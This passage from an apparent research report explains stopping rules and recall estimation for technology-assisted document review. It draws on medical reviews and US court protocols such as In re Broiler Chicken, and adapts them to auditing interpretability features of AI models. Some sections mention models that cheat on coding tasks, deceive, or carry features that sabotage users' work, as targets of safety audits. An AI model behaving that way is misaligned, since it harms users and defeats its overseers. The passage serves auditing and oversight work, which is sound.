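Next, they rank the remaining records with a different kind of model and keep screening until they again see about 50 irrelevant records in a row. Finally, someone else rechecks the excluded records that look most likely to be relevant.

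The procedure assumes that the key papers are a fair test of the search and that a short run of irrelevant records means few relevant ones remain. The experts doubted the first assumption because people tend to name papers by colleagues. They still thought the key papers were useful as a check, but not for training the model. The second assumption is weak when relevant records are rare, for the same reason as in legal review.

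Switching to a different classifier is the most useful idea for features, because a classifier trained on written explanations might miss a group of features that one trained on feature directions would rank highly. Known or planted features could take the place of key papers.

Boetje and van de Schoot call the numbers in their SAFE procedure arbitrary examples and advise requiring a longer run of irrelevant records before stopping in medicine. They have not compared SAFE with other methods, so its error rate is unknown. Reviews still use it, including *The AI risk repository*, a catalogue of risks from AI.

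### Extrapolating the discovery curve

The hypergeometric test does not account for relevant records becoming rarer further down a good ranking. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam (2023), in *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes*, fit a curve to this decline and extend it over the unread records. A point process is a statistical model of events scattered along a line. Here the line is the ranking, and each event is a relevant record.

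One of the four curves they tried is exponential:

λ(x) = a × e^(bx)

Here λ(x) is the chance that the record at position x is relevant, and b is negative, so the chance falls as x grows. The area under the curve beyond the last record screened is the expected number of relevant records still to be found. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution with this mean, so the method uses a high value from that distribution in case more relevant records remain than expected.

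Suppose that half the records at the top of a long ranking are relevant and that this rate falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 500 places. After 2,000 records, reviewers will have found about 245 relevant ones, and the curve predicts 4.6 more. Under a Poisson distribution, there is a 95% chance that eight or fewer remain. Estimated recall is therefore at least 245 ÷ 253, or 97%, so a team with a 95% recall target would stop without any random sampling.

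The estimate is reliable only if the unread records follow the same pattern as those already read. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam tested their preferred curve, which petroleum engineers use to predict the decline of oil wells, on 30 medical reviews with a target of 90% recall. Reviewers had to read only 15% of the records on average, and recall reached the target in 27 of the 30 reviews. In the other three, a long run of irrelevant records before the last relevant ones made the curve fall too fast. A curve with a slower decline reached the target in all 30, but reviewers had to read 28% of the records. Both curves performed worse on poor rankings, and the oil-well curve's performance fell much more.

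The method's confidence setting does not bound the error rate. Lowering the setting from 80% to 20% reduced the share of medical reviews that reached the 90% target only from 90% to 87%. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam warn users not to interpret the setting as the probability of success.

### Counting overlaps between models

Chao's estimator infers the number of missed items from how many models found each known one, so it needs no curve. Bron and colleagues demonstrate it on a collection of 2,481 documents, 120 of them relevant. They used four classifiers and a fifth searcher that picked documents at random. After 500 documents, the five had found 92 relevant ones between them. Of these, 40 had been found by exactly one searcher and 33 by exactly two, so the estimated number still missing was 40² ÷ (2 × 33), or about 24. The estimated total was therefore 116, close to the true 120, but the 95%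 interval was wide, from 103 to 145.

The method assumes that the classifiers search independently. Bron and colleagues train each one on its own labels, so when one finds a document, the others are not led to it. However, all four use the same word counts, so unusual wording could make them all miss the same document. This is one reason to treat the estimated total as a lower bound.

Bron and colleagues also tested the hypergeometric method, simulating 30 reviews on each of 94 collections with a 95% target. The cautious version of Chao's method, which uses the upper end of the interval, required 40% of the reading but reached the target in only 70% of runs. The hypergeometric test with random sampling required 82% of the reading and reached the target in nearly all runs.

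### Fifteen methods on 81 collections

In *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026) compared 15 stopping methods on 81 collections. They simulated up to three reviews of each collection, 223 in all. The collections had 3,600 records on average, about 5% of them relevant. The table shows selected results for a 95% target. Extra reading is the number of records reviewers read after the ideal stopping point, as a share of the records remaining at that point.

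| Method | Runs that missed the target | Average recall | Average extra reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypergeometric test | 0% | 100% | 34% |
| Quantile binomial rule from legal review | 0% | 100% | 52% |
| Classifier probabilities, cautious version | 0% | 100% | 48% |
| Estimate from an initial random sample | 51% | 89% | 14% |
| Point process | 60% | 53% | 0% |

The hypergeometric test was the only method that never missed a target at any setting. It was very cautious, averaging 98% recall when the target was 80%. The quantile binomial rule missed an 80% target in 1% of runs, and the measure of its extra reading excludes the work of finding its sample. The cautious probability rule missed that target in 3% of runs. It often required reading almost everything, but in about 4% of cases across all settings it stopped too early and lost up to half of the relevant records.

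The researchers disclose that one of them co-invented the hypergeometric test. They have published their code. Bron and colleagues had already found the same pattern. The comparison does not include SAFE or Chao's method.

The point process did far worse here than in Stevenson and Bin-Hezam's own tests. This may be partly because every simulated review began with 500 records in random order. Relevant records therefore became more frequent when the ranking took over, whereas the model is based on a steady decline. The random start may also explain why stopping after a fixed run of irrelevant records gave an average recall of only 34%. At 5% prevalence, 500 random records will usually contain a run of 50 irrelevant ones, so the rule could have stopped a review before the ranking began. Bron and colleagues started with known relevant documents and found that stopping after 200 irrelevant documents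 in a row gave an average recall of 98%.

Repke and colleagues also saw plateaus, where reviewers found nothing new for a while and then found more relevant records. They suspect the ranking model gets stuck on one cluster until it reaches another, as in the example of lying and code features. Most methods stopped the review too early at these plateaus. A larger random sample at the start made plateaus less common, presumably because it gave the model examples from more clusters.

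The simulations followed the ranking after the initial sample, so they must have used the ranked version of the hypergeometric test. Its perfect record is good evidence that the ranked tail is usually a safe substitute for a random sample of medical abstracts. It is weaker evidence for features, because the simulations excluded collections with fewer than 1% relevant records, and safety-relevant features are probably much rarer than that.

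### Stopping when the conclusion is settled

All these methods treat recall as the goal. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, argue that a recall target can force reviewers to keep reading after the review's conclusion has stopped changing. Recall also gives every study equal weight, although one large trial may matter more than several small ones.

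They studied reviews of diagnostic tests, where a doctor may only need to know whether a test is good enough. Their questions included whether the test detects at least 75% of people with the disease and whether it wrongly flags fewer than 10% of those without it. After each relevant study, their main method pools the results so far and calculates a 95% confidence interval. Reviewers stop when the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold.

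Fletcher and Stevenson tried this on 135 outcomes, each an evaluation of a test for a particular use. For false alarms, the early conclusion agreed with the conclusion from all the studies 97% of the time, although reviewers had read only 15% of the records and found 31% of the relevant studies. For detection, the two conclusions agreed 92.6% of the time, after reviewers had read 26% of the records and found 42% of the relevant studies.

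These results show that low recall often does no harm to a yes-or-no answer, but not that the new rule is always better than the old ones. On detection, a version of the knee method agreed with the full evidence 98.1% of the time with about as much reading as the new rule. The full evidence is only the studies the original reviewers found, so the comparison cannot reveal an error caused by publication bias. Anyone who wants the best estimate of a test's accuracy, rather than a yes-or-no answer about one threshold, still has a reason to find the remaining studies.

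Some safety questions have the same form. An auditor who wants to know whether a model cheats on more than 1% of coding tasks can stop testing once the interval is clearly above or below 1%. A search for dangerous features can also end early if it finds one. If a company's policy forbids releasing a model with a feature that makes it sabotage its users' work, one confirmed feature of that kind is enough to block the release, whatever the search's recall.

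Clearing a model is harder because many harmless features do not offset a dangerous one in the way that a large trial can outweigh a small one. One missed feature could reverse the conclusion, so the natural target would be 100%. The null hypothesis would then be that at least one relevant feature remains, and the hypergeometric test could reject it only after reviewers had read more than 95% of the pool and found no relevant features. The ranked version never ended a review early when Bron and colleagues set a 100% target. A 95% target is easier to reach, but it allows reviewers to miss ten of 200 relevant features, possibly including the one for sabotage.

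## In re Broiler Chicken: a court-ordered protocol for estimating recall

A stopping rule helps a team decide when to end its own review. In a lawsuit, the other side also needs some assurance that the review was thorough, but it can't see the documents that the review left out. In January 2018 the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered the parties in a large case to provide that assurance by random sampling. The case, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), concerned claims that chicken producers had conspired to raise prices. Maura Grossman, one of the two developers of continuous active learning, wrote the order as special master, an expert a court appoints to manage part of a case. The protocol applies to any method of review, including reading everything, and courts have adopted it in some later cases.

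### Three groups and one mixed sample

The check begins once a party believes it has found substantially all the relevant documents. The party divides its collection into three groups:

1. documents that the review found relevant
2. documents that a person read and rejected
3. documents that nobody read because the TAR software excluded them

It then draws random samples of 500 documents from the first group, 500 from the second and 2,000 from the third. If people read the whole collection, there is no third group, so the party draws 2,500 from the second. A party that considers these samples too burdensome can ask for smaller ones.

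The party mixes the 3,000 documents and gives them to an expert, a lawyer who knows the case and the requests. The expert labels each document as relevant or not without knowing which group it came from or how anyone labelled it before.

Afterwards, the other side and the special master receive a table of all 3,000 documents. It gives each document's identifying number and group, whether the expert found it relevant and, if so, whether it is privileged. They also receive the recall estimate and a copy of every relevant, non-privileged document in the sample that the party had not already identified for production. The other side can use the table to redo the arithmetic and the copies to judge how much the missed documents matter. The two sides then try to agree on whether the review is substantially complete. If they can't, the special master decides, and either side can ask the court to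 review the decision.

### The recall formula

An appendix to the order explains how to estimate the number of relevant documents in each group:

relevant documents in a group ≈ size of the group × relevant documents in its sample ÷ size of its sample

Recall is the estimate for the first group divided by the sum of the estimates for all three. Here is an example with invented counts:

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
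|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found relevant | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 |
| Read and rejected | 200,000 | 500 | 10 | 4,000 |
| Never read | 700,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 7,000 |

Estimated recall is 90,000 ÷ 101,000, or about 89%.

Many legal teams sample only the unread documents and assume that the reviewers labelled everything else correctly. In the example, this shortcut would give a recall of 100,000 ÷ 107,000, or 93%. The difference is small because the reviewers made few mistakes.

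*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, applies the order's sample sizes to a worse case. Reviewers have marked 250,000 documents relevant and rejected 750,000, and 4 million remain unread. The shortcut puts recall at 76%. But the expert confirms only 450 of the 500 sampled documents that reviewers marked relevant, and considers 200 of the 500 sampled rejected documents relevant. This means the reviewers rejected about 300,000 relevant documents, and recall is only 37%.

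A similar gap appeared in the 2026 test on opioid documents, in which contract lawyers rejected about a third of the documents that an expert considered responsive. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the review team estimated recall at 100% by checking the unread documents, while a blind sample of the whole collection gave an estimate of 64%. The team's check found no relevant documents among those the software had set aside, but it could not detect the lawyers' mistakes because it did not sample the documents they had rejected.

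### Why the expert works blind

An expert may judge a document differently if they know where it came from. For example, someone labelling previously unread documents for a party that wants to finish the review has a reason to find none of them relevant. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, consider it well established that such knowledge influences reviewers whatever their motives, and that even the order of the documents can influence them.

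A lawsuit over the collapse of an Irish insurer suggests how misleading a recall estimate can be when it uses only unread documents. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues describe how barristers searched for documents in ten broad categories. For six of these, the team estimated the recall of a commercial TAR tool in two ways. One estimate used only unread documents. The other also covered documents that reviewers had mislabelled and documents that a rival tool had found. The estimate from unread documents was 1 to 32 percentage points higher in five categories and 14 points lower in the sixth.

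Using different barristers to label the unread documents did not solve the problem. In one category, their labels put the tool's recall at 93%, compared with 43% in the fuller check. In another category, which had no fuller check, the two estimates from unread documents were 98% and 100%. That category was defined so vaguely that reviewers could justify rejecting almost everything in the sample. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blind coding, because the fuller check also drew on more groups of documents. Two members of the research team had also developed the rival tool. But the results suggest that a new reviewer is not enough if that reviewer knows every document comes from the unread pile.

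### How certain the estimate is

The 89% recall estimate in the example depends in part on just 30 relevant documents in the second and third samples. A different random draw might have contained 20 or 40, so the estimate needs an interval.

The simplest method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, on the assumption that estimates of recall follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. For the example, this gives 86% to 93%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, tested nine methods and recommends a different one, which works as follows:

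1. For each group, take the sample size n and the number of relevant documents in the sample, r. Draw a plausible number of relevant documents for the rest of the group from a beta-binomial distribution with parameters r + 0.5 and n − r + 0.5. For the unread group in the example, these are 20.5 and 1,980.5.
2. Add r to each number drawn, and calculate recall from the totals.
3. Repeat this 40,000 times and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results.

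This gives about 85% to 92%, so the choice of method hardly matters in the example. It matters much more when the samples contain few relevant documents. In one of Webber's examples, a search returns 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and leaves 3,000 relevant documents among 100,000 others, so true recall is 25%. If an evaluator samples 100 documents from each group, estimated recall averages 31%. About 5% of the time, the sample of unretrieved documents will contain nothing relevant, so the evaluator will estimate recall at 100% and the simple interval will run from 100% to 100%.

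In Webber's simulations of legal searches, the simple 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time on average, while those from the recommended method did so 95% of the time. The simple method can also produce impossible values, such as an upper limit of 107% for one team in a 2009 research competition.

Lawyers often make the related mistake of quoting the two-point margin of error of a 2,400-document elusion sample as the margin for recall. In the example, two percent of the 700,000 unread documents is 14,000, twice the estimated number of relevant unread documents.

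The order does not require a confidence interval for recall, but its sample sizes are suitable for computing one. Webber found that drawing about 20% of the sample from the retrieved documents and 80% from the rest usually gives close to the narrowest possible interval, and the order's split is 17% to 83%. Webber's method gives the stated coverage only on average over many reviews, so its interval is weaker than a recall guarantee. Webber notes that anyone who needs guaranteed minimum coverage must use an exact method.

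### Why 70% to 80% can be a good result

Under the order, a recall estimate of around 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review. The search is meant to find substantially everything, but this range allows for disagreement between competent reviewers, which lowers measured recall even if nobody has been careless. Grossman and Cormack expect one competent team to accept at most about 70% of the documents that another marks relevant.

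Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, quote the researcher Ellen Voorhees, who put the practical upper limit of retrieval at 65% recall with 65% precision, because people agree with each other about relevance only to that extent. Human reviewers' recall was between 46% and 54% in a 2010 study of legal review by Roitblat and colleagues, and between 25% and 80%, with an average of 59%, in a 2011 study by Grossman and Cormack. Other researchers have reported considerably more than 65% for TAR methods that learn from reviewers' labels, so 65% is not a strict limit.

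The Irish barristers had the same training and briefings, but pairs of them agreed on between 56% and 97% of the documents they both read. These percentages count documents that both rejected as agreement, so they aren't comparable with the 70% figure. One category went through two reviews with different pairs, and agreement was 89% in the first and 56% in the second.

Some barristers also drifted away from the definition of relevance as they worked. Four of them reviewed one category at similar speeds, and by the 35th batch one was marking 3% of documents relevant while another was marking 100%. The disagreements were not mostly about borderline cases. When pairs of reviewers used a four-point scale in one category, one reviewer felt strongly that the document was relevant and the other considered it irrelevant in 113 of 2,399 cases.

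This disagreement affects the worked example, where the expert found 2% of the rejected documents relevant. Grossman and Cormack expect closer to 10%, which would raise the number of wrongly rejected documents to 20,000 and lower recall to 77%. They also expect the expert to confirm about 70% of the documents that the review found relevant, rather than 90%. With both changes, recall would be 72%.

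An expert's mistakes can also make recall look too low. Webber warns that when relevant documents are rare, wrongly marking even a few irrelevant ones as relevant can greatly inflate the estimate of how many a review missed. If the expert wrongly accepted 1% of irrelevant documents, a sample of 2,000 unread documents would appear to contain about 20 relevant ones even if the true number were zero. In the example, these errors would account for all 7,000 relevant documents supposedly left unread.

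### Why the figure does not decide the matter

The order states that a review with recall somewhat below the 70% to 80% range may still be adequate, and that one within or above that range may not be. One reason is that the estimate depends on who supplies the reference labels. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a party that takes an expert's labels and changes 30% of the relevant ones to irrelevant. Recall is 70% when measured against the original labels, which seems acceptable, but at most 49% against those of a second, independent expert, because that expert would accept only about 70% of the documents the first expert marked relevant.

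*Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) considers recall estimates valid only if the labels are independent of the review. The Broiler Chicken order only partly ensures this. The expert labels documents without knowing how the reviewers labeled them, but the party whose review is being tested chooses the expert, and may choose a lawyer who took part in that review. An expert who wrote the reviewers' instructions would probably make the same mistakes they did. A recall estimate of 89% could mean that the review was excellent, or that the expert and the reviewers had learned the same definition of relevance.

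An expert's labels can also change. After the opioid test, the researchers showed their expert the AI tool's reasons for selecting documents that the expert had marked irrelevant. The expert reclassified ten as relevant and six as borderline. Cameron points out that nobody can tell whether the expert was correcting mistakes or had merely been persuaded, because there was no second expert. The researchers also didn't test whether similar arguments would have made the expert reject documents they had marked relevant.

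The other reason is that some missed documents matter more than others. The order requires the parties to consider whether the missed documents are new and important, or marginal and repetitive. In the worked example, the other side would look at the 30 relevant documents from the rejected and unread samples. Each of the 20 from the unread sample stands for about 350 documents in the collection. If all 20 were copies of the same industry newsletter, further review would add little. If six were messages between executives about cutting production, the unread group would contain roughly 2,100 such messages, and the party should resume its review.

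Grossman and Cormack explain that most relevant documents, perhaps 70% or more, tend to resemble one another and matter little. A few unusual ones may matter a great deal, and Grossman and Cormack consider a review deficient if it systematically misses them, whatever its recall. A random sample may not reveal the problem. If 50 crucial documents were among the 700,000 unread ones, a sample of 2,000 would contain at least one of them only about 13% of the time. Grossman and Cormack therefore also recommend targeted searches of the excluded documents for as many different kinds of relevant document as possible.

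### Documents outside the collection

The order assumes the parties have already established that the collection is complete. A party may use keywords to shrink the collection before the review begins, and the documents removed this way are in none of the three groups. If the keywords had kept only 70% of the relevant documents, the 89% recall in the example would be about 62% overall. The order lets the other side challenge the keywords through a separate procedure.

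In their 2020 version of the protocol, Grossman and Cormack add a fourth group, the documents excluded by keywords, and sample 1,600 of them. If that sample contained nothing relevant, then at 95% confidence at most 0.23% of the group would be relevant, which could still be 2,300 documents in a group of a million. Even this version can't detect documents that the party never collected, such as messages on an executive's private phone.

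Removing dead features before a review is similar to filtering by keyword, and a feature team could sample the features it removed.

### Using the protocol for features

A feature review also produces rejected items. A person rejects some features after reading a few activating texts, and a language model may filter out many more. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this filtering in AuditBench. A team that sampled only the features that neither had examined would miss the mistakes made at both steps. Sampling the person's rejections and the model's rejections separately would also show which step was losing more relevant features.

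Blind coding would require hiding a feature's rank, activation score and earlier reviewers' notes as well as its group, because any of these could reveal how the review had treated it. The expert should also judge the feature from its activating texts and, if relevance depends on what the feature causes, from the results of steering, rather than from its automatic explanation. If a misleading explanation led the first reviewer to reject a relevant feature, an expert who reads the same explanation will probably reject it too, and the mistake will not lower the recall estimate.

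Feature splitting makes it especially useful to consider what kinds of features a review missed. Missing more features for a kind of lie that the review had already found would lower recall, but those features might reveal little new. A missed feature for a kind of deception that the review had not found would be a good reason to resume the search, even if estimated recall were high.

The 70% to 80% range should not be applied to features, because it reflects how often reviewers of documents agree. A feature team could set its own standard with a control that Grossman and Cormack proposed in 2020, when they knew of nobody who had tried it. Two equally qualified people would label the validation sample independently, and one set of labels would serve as the reference. If the review's recall and precision against that reference were at least as high as the other person's, the review would have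 done as well as a qualified person reading the whole dictionary. The order's sample sizes would also need to change, since relevant features are probably much rarer than relevant documents.

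## Disputes over recall in court: contested estimates, manipulation and blinded checks

US courts accepted technology-assisted review (TAR) before they had worked out how to check its results. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck became the first judge to approve it. Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations* quotes his aim of higher recall and precision than another method would give, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. The same year, a Virginia state court allowed TAR over objections in *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck warned that holding TAR to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review could discourage its use, because arguments about the method might cost more than TAR saved.

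Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the legal standard. The lawyer who signs a response certifies that it follows a reasonable inquiry, but the rule gives no minimum recall. Francis (2021), in *Report and Recommendation*, reviewed the case law as special master in an antitrust case about chemicals. He found that a search need not be perfect, and that the party holding the documents may choose any reasonable method. But a party that uses software to search hundreds of thousands of documents must also validate the result. Courts disagree about how much of the process the party must disclose.

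### The peanut farmers' case: a margin of error with a cap

In June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia adapted the Broiler Chicken procedure for an antitrust case brought by peanut farmers. Under its *Validation Protocol Order* (2020), a party divides its documents into only two groups, those the review marked relevant and all the others. It samples 300 documents from the first group. The sample from the second must be large enough to reduce the margin of error on recall to three percentage points at 95% confidence, but need not exceed 2,500 documents. As before, an expert labels the combined sample blind.

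The Broiler Chicken order fixed sample sizes without requiring any particular precision, so requiring a margin of error is an improvement. Whether a party can achieve that margin depends on how rare relevant documents are. Suppose a review of a million documents marks 100,000 as relevant, 90,000 of them correctly, and misses another 10,000. Recall is 90%, and sampling 300 of the marked documents and 2,500 of the rest gives a margin of just over three points. If relevant documents were a tenth as common, the second sample would contain only two or three missed documents on average. If it contained none, estimated recall would be 100%, and if it contained five, about 82%. The party would still have complied, because the cap overrides the margin.

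Combining rejected and unread documents in one group also makes it harder to see which step lost the relevant ones. However, the order does consider what the missed documents contain. It keeps the 70% to 80% recall range as a guide, but if the samples suggest that many important, non-duplicate documents remain, the party must continue the review and validate it again. The judge set these terms before the parties carried out the check, so the order contains no measured recall.

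### The earplug litigation: a sample the sides could not agree on

In the litigation over 3M's Combat Arms earplugs, the parties carried out an elusion test but met several times without agreeing how many of the sampled documents were relevant, according to *Pretrial Order No. 44* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, 2020). The case's original TAR protocol, included in the court protocols collected in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022), called for a validation sample of 1,750 documents.

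Each sampled document stood for many unread ones. The parties eventually agreed to treat 28 of the sampled documents as relevant, but only for training a new model. If all 28 really were relevant, elusion (the share of unread documents that are relevant) was 1.6%. The unread pool held at least 250,000 documents, so at least 4,000 relevant ones would have remained. If only half of the 28 were relevant, at least 2,000 would have remained.

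Such disagreement is common even without a lawsuit at stake. In the studies that Cormack and Grossman collected in 2026, pairs of professional reviewers agreed on only 16% to 35% of the documents that at least one of them had marked relevant. By the same measure, a single expert who judged the same documents twice agreed with himself on 60% to 81%.

The judge adopted a compromise that did not settle how many relevant documents had been missed. The two sides would label 1,500 more documents together to help train the new model. Of these, 900 came from the 250,000 that had scored just below the original cut-off, 100 had a score of exactly 50 out of 100, and 500 came from searches on five topics. The court would decide any labels still in dispute. 3M would then review at least 5,000 of the unread documents, in ranked batches of 1,000. It could stop when a batch contained fewer than 45 relevant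 documents, or once it had handed over another 32,500 documents.

If 3M stopped because a batch contained fewer than 45 relevant documents, both sides would label the next 1,000 documents together. If they found 65 or more relevant ones, 3M would have to review at least 3,000 more documents, unless it reached the production limit first. Later batches should contain fewer relevant documents if the ranking works, so a rise from below 45 to 65 would suggest that 3M had been labelling too strictly. The joint batch therefore checked 3M's labels as well as its stopping point, with some allowance for ordinary disagreement.

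Unusually, this arrangement let the plaintiffs read and label documents that the company's software had rejected. But a threshold of 45 in 1,000 measures precision at the end of the review, and recall could still be low if the remaining pool were large. The rule would work as badly for features as the other rules of thumb for stopping, because relevant features are so rare.

### *In re Diisocyanates*: recall of which step?

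In the chemicals case, the parties disagreed about which steps a recall estimate should cover. The plaintiffs accused several companies of conspiring to raise the prices of two ingredients of polyurethane. The companies had collected more than 10 million documents. They proposed to filter these with keywords, estimate from a random sample how many of the remaining documents were relevant, and use continuous active learning until they had found 70% of that number. They would then check the result by sampling the unread documents.

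Francis illustrated the plan with a filtered collection of 100,000 documents. If 72 of 2,400 sampled documents were relevant, the companies would expect 3,000 in all and pause after finding 2,100. If 5% of a second sample, drawn from the 30,000 documents still unread, were relevant, about 1,500 relevant documents would remain. Recall would be about 58%, so the review would resume. The second sample is necessary because the first gives only a rough estimate. Finding 72 relevant documents is consistent with a total of about 2,300 to 3,700, so 2,100 could be between 57% and 91% of the total.

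The plaintiffs, with Maura Grossman as their expert, wanted a blind sample of 5,000 documents: 500 that the review had found relevant, 1,500 that reviewers had rejected, 1,500 that TAR had excluded and 1,500 that keywords had removed. They also wanted the review to continue until two successive batches each contained no more than 5% to 10% relevant documents, and none of those documents was new or more than marginally relevant.

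Both sides accepted that courts often consider 70% to 80% recall reasonable, but the companies measured recall only among documents that passed the keyword filter. In Grossman's example, the keywords keep 70% of the relevant documents and TAR finds 70% of those, so the companies would report 70% recall after finding only 49% of all relevant documents. According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), the software alone may need 85% to 95% recall for the whole process to reach 70% to 80%.

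The filter mattered a great deal here because the companies' keywords matched 29% to 55% of their documents, depending on the company, while the plaintiffs' matched 67% to 87%. The companies objected to the cost of the broader list but had not systematically tested how many relevant documents their own list would miss. They wanted the phrase "in person" to count only if a document also named a competitor. Francis pointed out that people arranging such a meeting are at least as likely to write that they are seeing "Joe" as to name the competitor.

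He also faulted the companies for ignoring what the last batches contained. If the relevant documents in them were all routine invoices, stopping would be sensible, but important documents would be a reason to continue. The plaintiffs' fixed threshold had the same problem, since more than 10% of a batch could be relevant even if all the relevant documents were invoices.

His treatment of reviewers' mistakes is less convincing. He thought the plaintiffs went too far by including these mistakes in the recall estimate, because courts had generally not required it and the time to correct them had passed. A court could instead ask for 72% or 75% rather than 70%. That works only if reviewers make few mistakes. If they rejected a third of the relevant documents they reviewed, as the contract lawyers did in the opioid test, only about half of all relevant documents would be produced even if the software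 found 75% of them.

Francis recommended that the court deny both sides' motions. The companies' plan was unreasonable, but he thought they should have the chance to propose a better one before the court imposed the plaintiffs' plan.

### How a party can make recall look better

The chemical companies were open about which step they would measure. Guha and colleagues studied how a party that runs its own review could bias it less visibly, either deliberately or by mistake. That party controls which examples the model learns from, how requests are combined, when the review stops and often how the validation sample is labelled. Each choice can leave a group of inconvenient documents unfound while the overall recall estimate remains acceptable.

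The simplest problem is that average recall can hide low recall for one type of document. In one example, 800 technical reports and 200 emails are relevant, and a review finds 700 of the reports and 50 of the emails. Overall recall is 75%, but recall is 87.5% for reports and 25% for emails. If people are more candid in emails, the review has missed much of the best evidence.

Epic Games raised a similar objection in its lawsuit against Apple. Of about 3.8 million documents Apple had produced, 2.2 million were versions of one automatic email about changes to iTunes content. Epic argued that Apple could exceed 75% recall overall while finding only 57% of the other relevant documents. The final protocol excluded from the recall calculation any set of duplicates or automatic messages that made up more than 2% of the collection.

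Feature splitting could have the same effect in a dictionary. Suppose 60 of 100 relevant features are near-copies that respond to one kind of lie, and the other 40 cover many different dangers. A review that found all 60 near-copies and only 15 of the others would have 75% recall, even though it missed 25 of the 40 features that cover different dangers.

A review can also stop before it reaches an unusual group of documents. Guha and colleagues simulated a review of two relevant documents and 1,329 irrelevant ones. Starting from one relevant document, the model confidently misclassified the other until about the 400th label. This was a single illustration with a simple model, and it did not use continuous active learning. The researchers think continuous active learning leaves fewer choices to manipulate, though its stopping point still matters. They acknowledge Cormack and Grossman's reassuring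 simulations but want tests on more kinds of data.

They propose several safeguards:

- The party reports recall separately for each request or type of document. If nobody knows the groups in advance, software can form clusters of similar documents.
- It draws a fresh random sample from documents that no person has read.
- The other side inspects the relevant documents that the review missed, to look for a pattern.
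- The party removes duplicates and discloses how it prepared the documents for the software.
- An independent auditor examines the system and its data under a duty of confidentiality.

In the longer term, they want public test collections, because companies that are often sued can use past cases to learn where a tool fails, while their opponents cannot.

Reporting recall separately for each group of documents is the most useful safeguard, but it is also the hardest to apply when relevant documents are rare. A group with three relevant documents in the sample gives almost no information about recall. Disclosure also costs money, and some defence lawyers argue that negotiations over TAR already cancel out its savings. Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse is possible but preventable, partly because courts can punish deliberate concealment, though they have no data on how often abuse happens.

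### Blind labels inside a live case

*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* compares reviewers who know what they are checking to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed able to do arithmetic until experts isolated it from the person asking the questions.

Cormack and colleagues added blind labelling to the review in the Irish insurer case. They object that in litigation the same decisions often train a model, determine when it stops and then measure its recall. They developed two procedures that build blind labels into the TAR process and compare its recall with the recall reviewers would have achieved by reading everything. Either TAR or exhaustive review can score higher, because the person supplying the reference labels does not know how the review treated a document.

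Suppose an independent reviewer marks 100 sampled documents relevant. TAR found 68 of them, and ordinary reviewers reading the whole collection would have found 66. A judge who saw only the 68% figure might think TAR had failed, even though it did slightly better than the ordinary reviewers would have. Peck had a similar comparison in mind in *Da Silva Moore*, and Grossman and Cormack proposed a similar control in 2020, using two equally qualified people.

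Comparing a ranking with a careful human reader suits a court, because the legal standard is whether a search was reasonable. The comparison is less reassuring in a safety audit. If both miss a feature that makes a model sabotage its users' work, the model is just as dangerous. A developer would need both the comparison, to judge its reviewers fairly, and a separate estimate of how many relevant features remain unfound.

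### Generative AI and the right to see the figures

Courts are now applying the rules for TAR to language models that classify documents by relevance. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case, LinkedIn used keywords to narrow its documents to 204,444. It then planned to use Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool, for the final relevance decisions, with people checking samples from each category the tool assigned. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* describes the order Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler signed on June 30, 2026.

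The plaintiffs asked her to forbid the keyword filter, to make LinkedIn run the tool on the complete files of 19 people, and to order disclosure of elusion estimates, error rates and the number of human reviewers. She refused all three. The files of two people alone came to about 800 gigabytes, and she found that processing everything would be disproportionate. The parties' existing protocol required them to disclose their use of TAR, which LinkedIn had done, but not to share validation results. To get those, the plaintiffs would first have to identify a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced.

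They had some reason to ask. In Redgrave's opioid test, only 28.6% of the documents the same tool selected were responsive. Cormack and Grossman found that the tool offered only two usable cut-offs, with no principled way to choose between them. Results from one collection cannot show how well the tool would work on LinkedIn's documents, and only LinkedIn had the data to measure that.

Beeler's approach prevents opponents from litigating every search. But a requesting party must show that something is missing before it can see the estimate of how much is missing. It can still look for gaps in other ways, such as by comparing the production with emails from another source.

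DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. The decision carries limited weight because the plaintiffs never challenged that part of the plan and the order binds no other court. In the UK, the Competition Appeal Tribunal was more guarded in *Gormsen v. Meta* (December 2025). It neither required nor prohibited AI that assists human reviewers under rigorous checks, but it questioned whether language models could handle such a complex case.

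Parties can avoid the disclosure problem by agreeing on terms beforehand. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) reports that both sides in *James v. Cerebras Systems* agreed to share their prompts, validation calculations and elusion rates. In another recent ruling, described in Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a district judge held that the AI prompts an expert's team had used to select documents for her were part of the basis for her opinions, though nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts.

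### How often courts saw a measured recall

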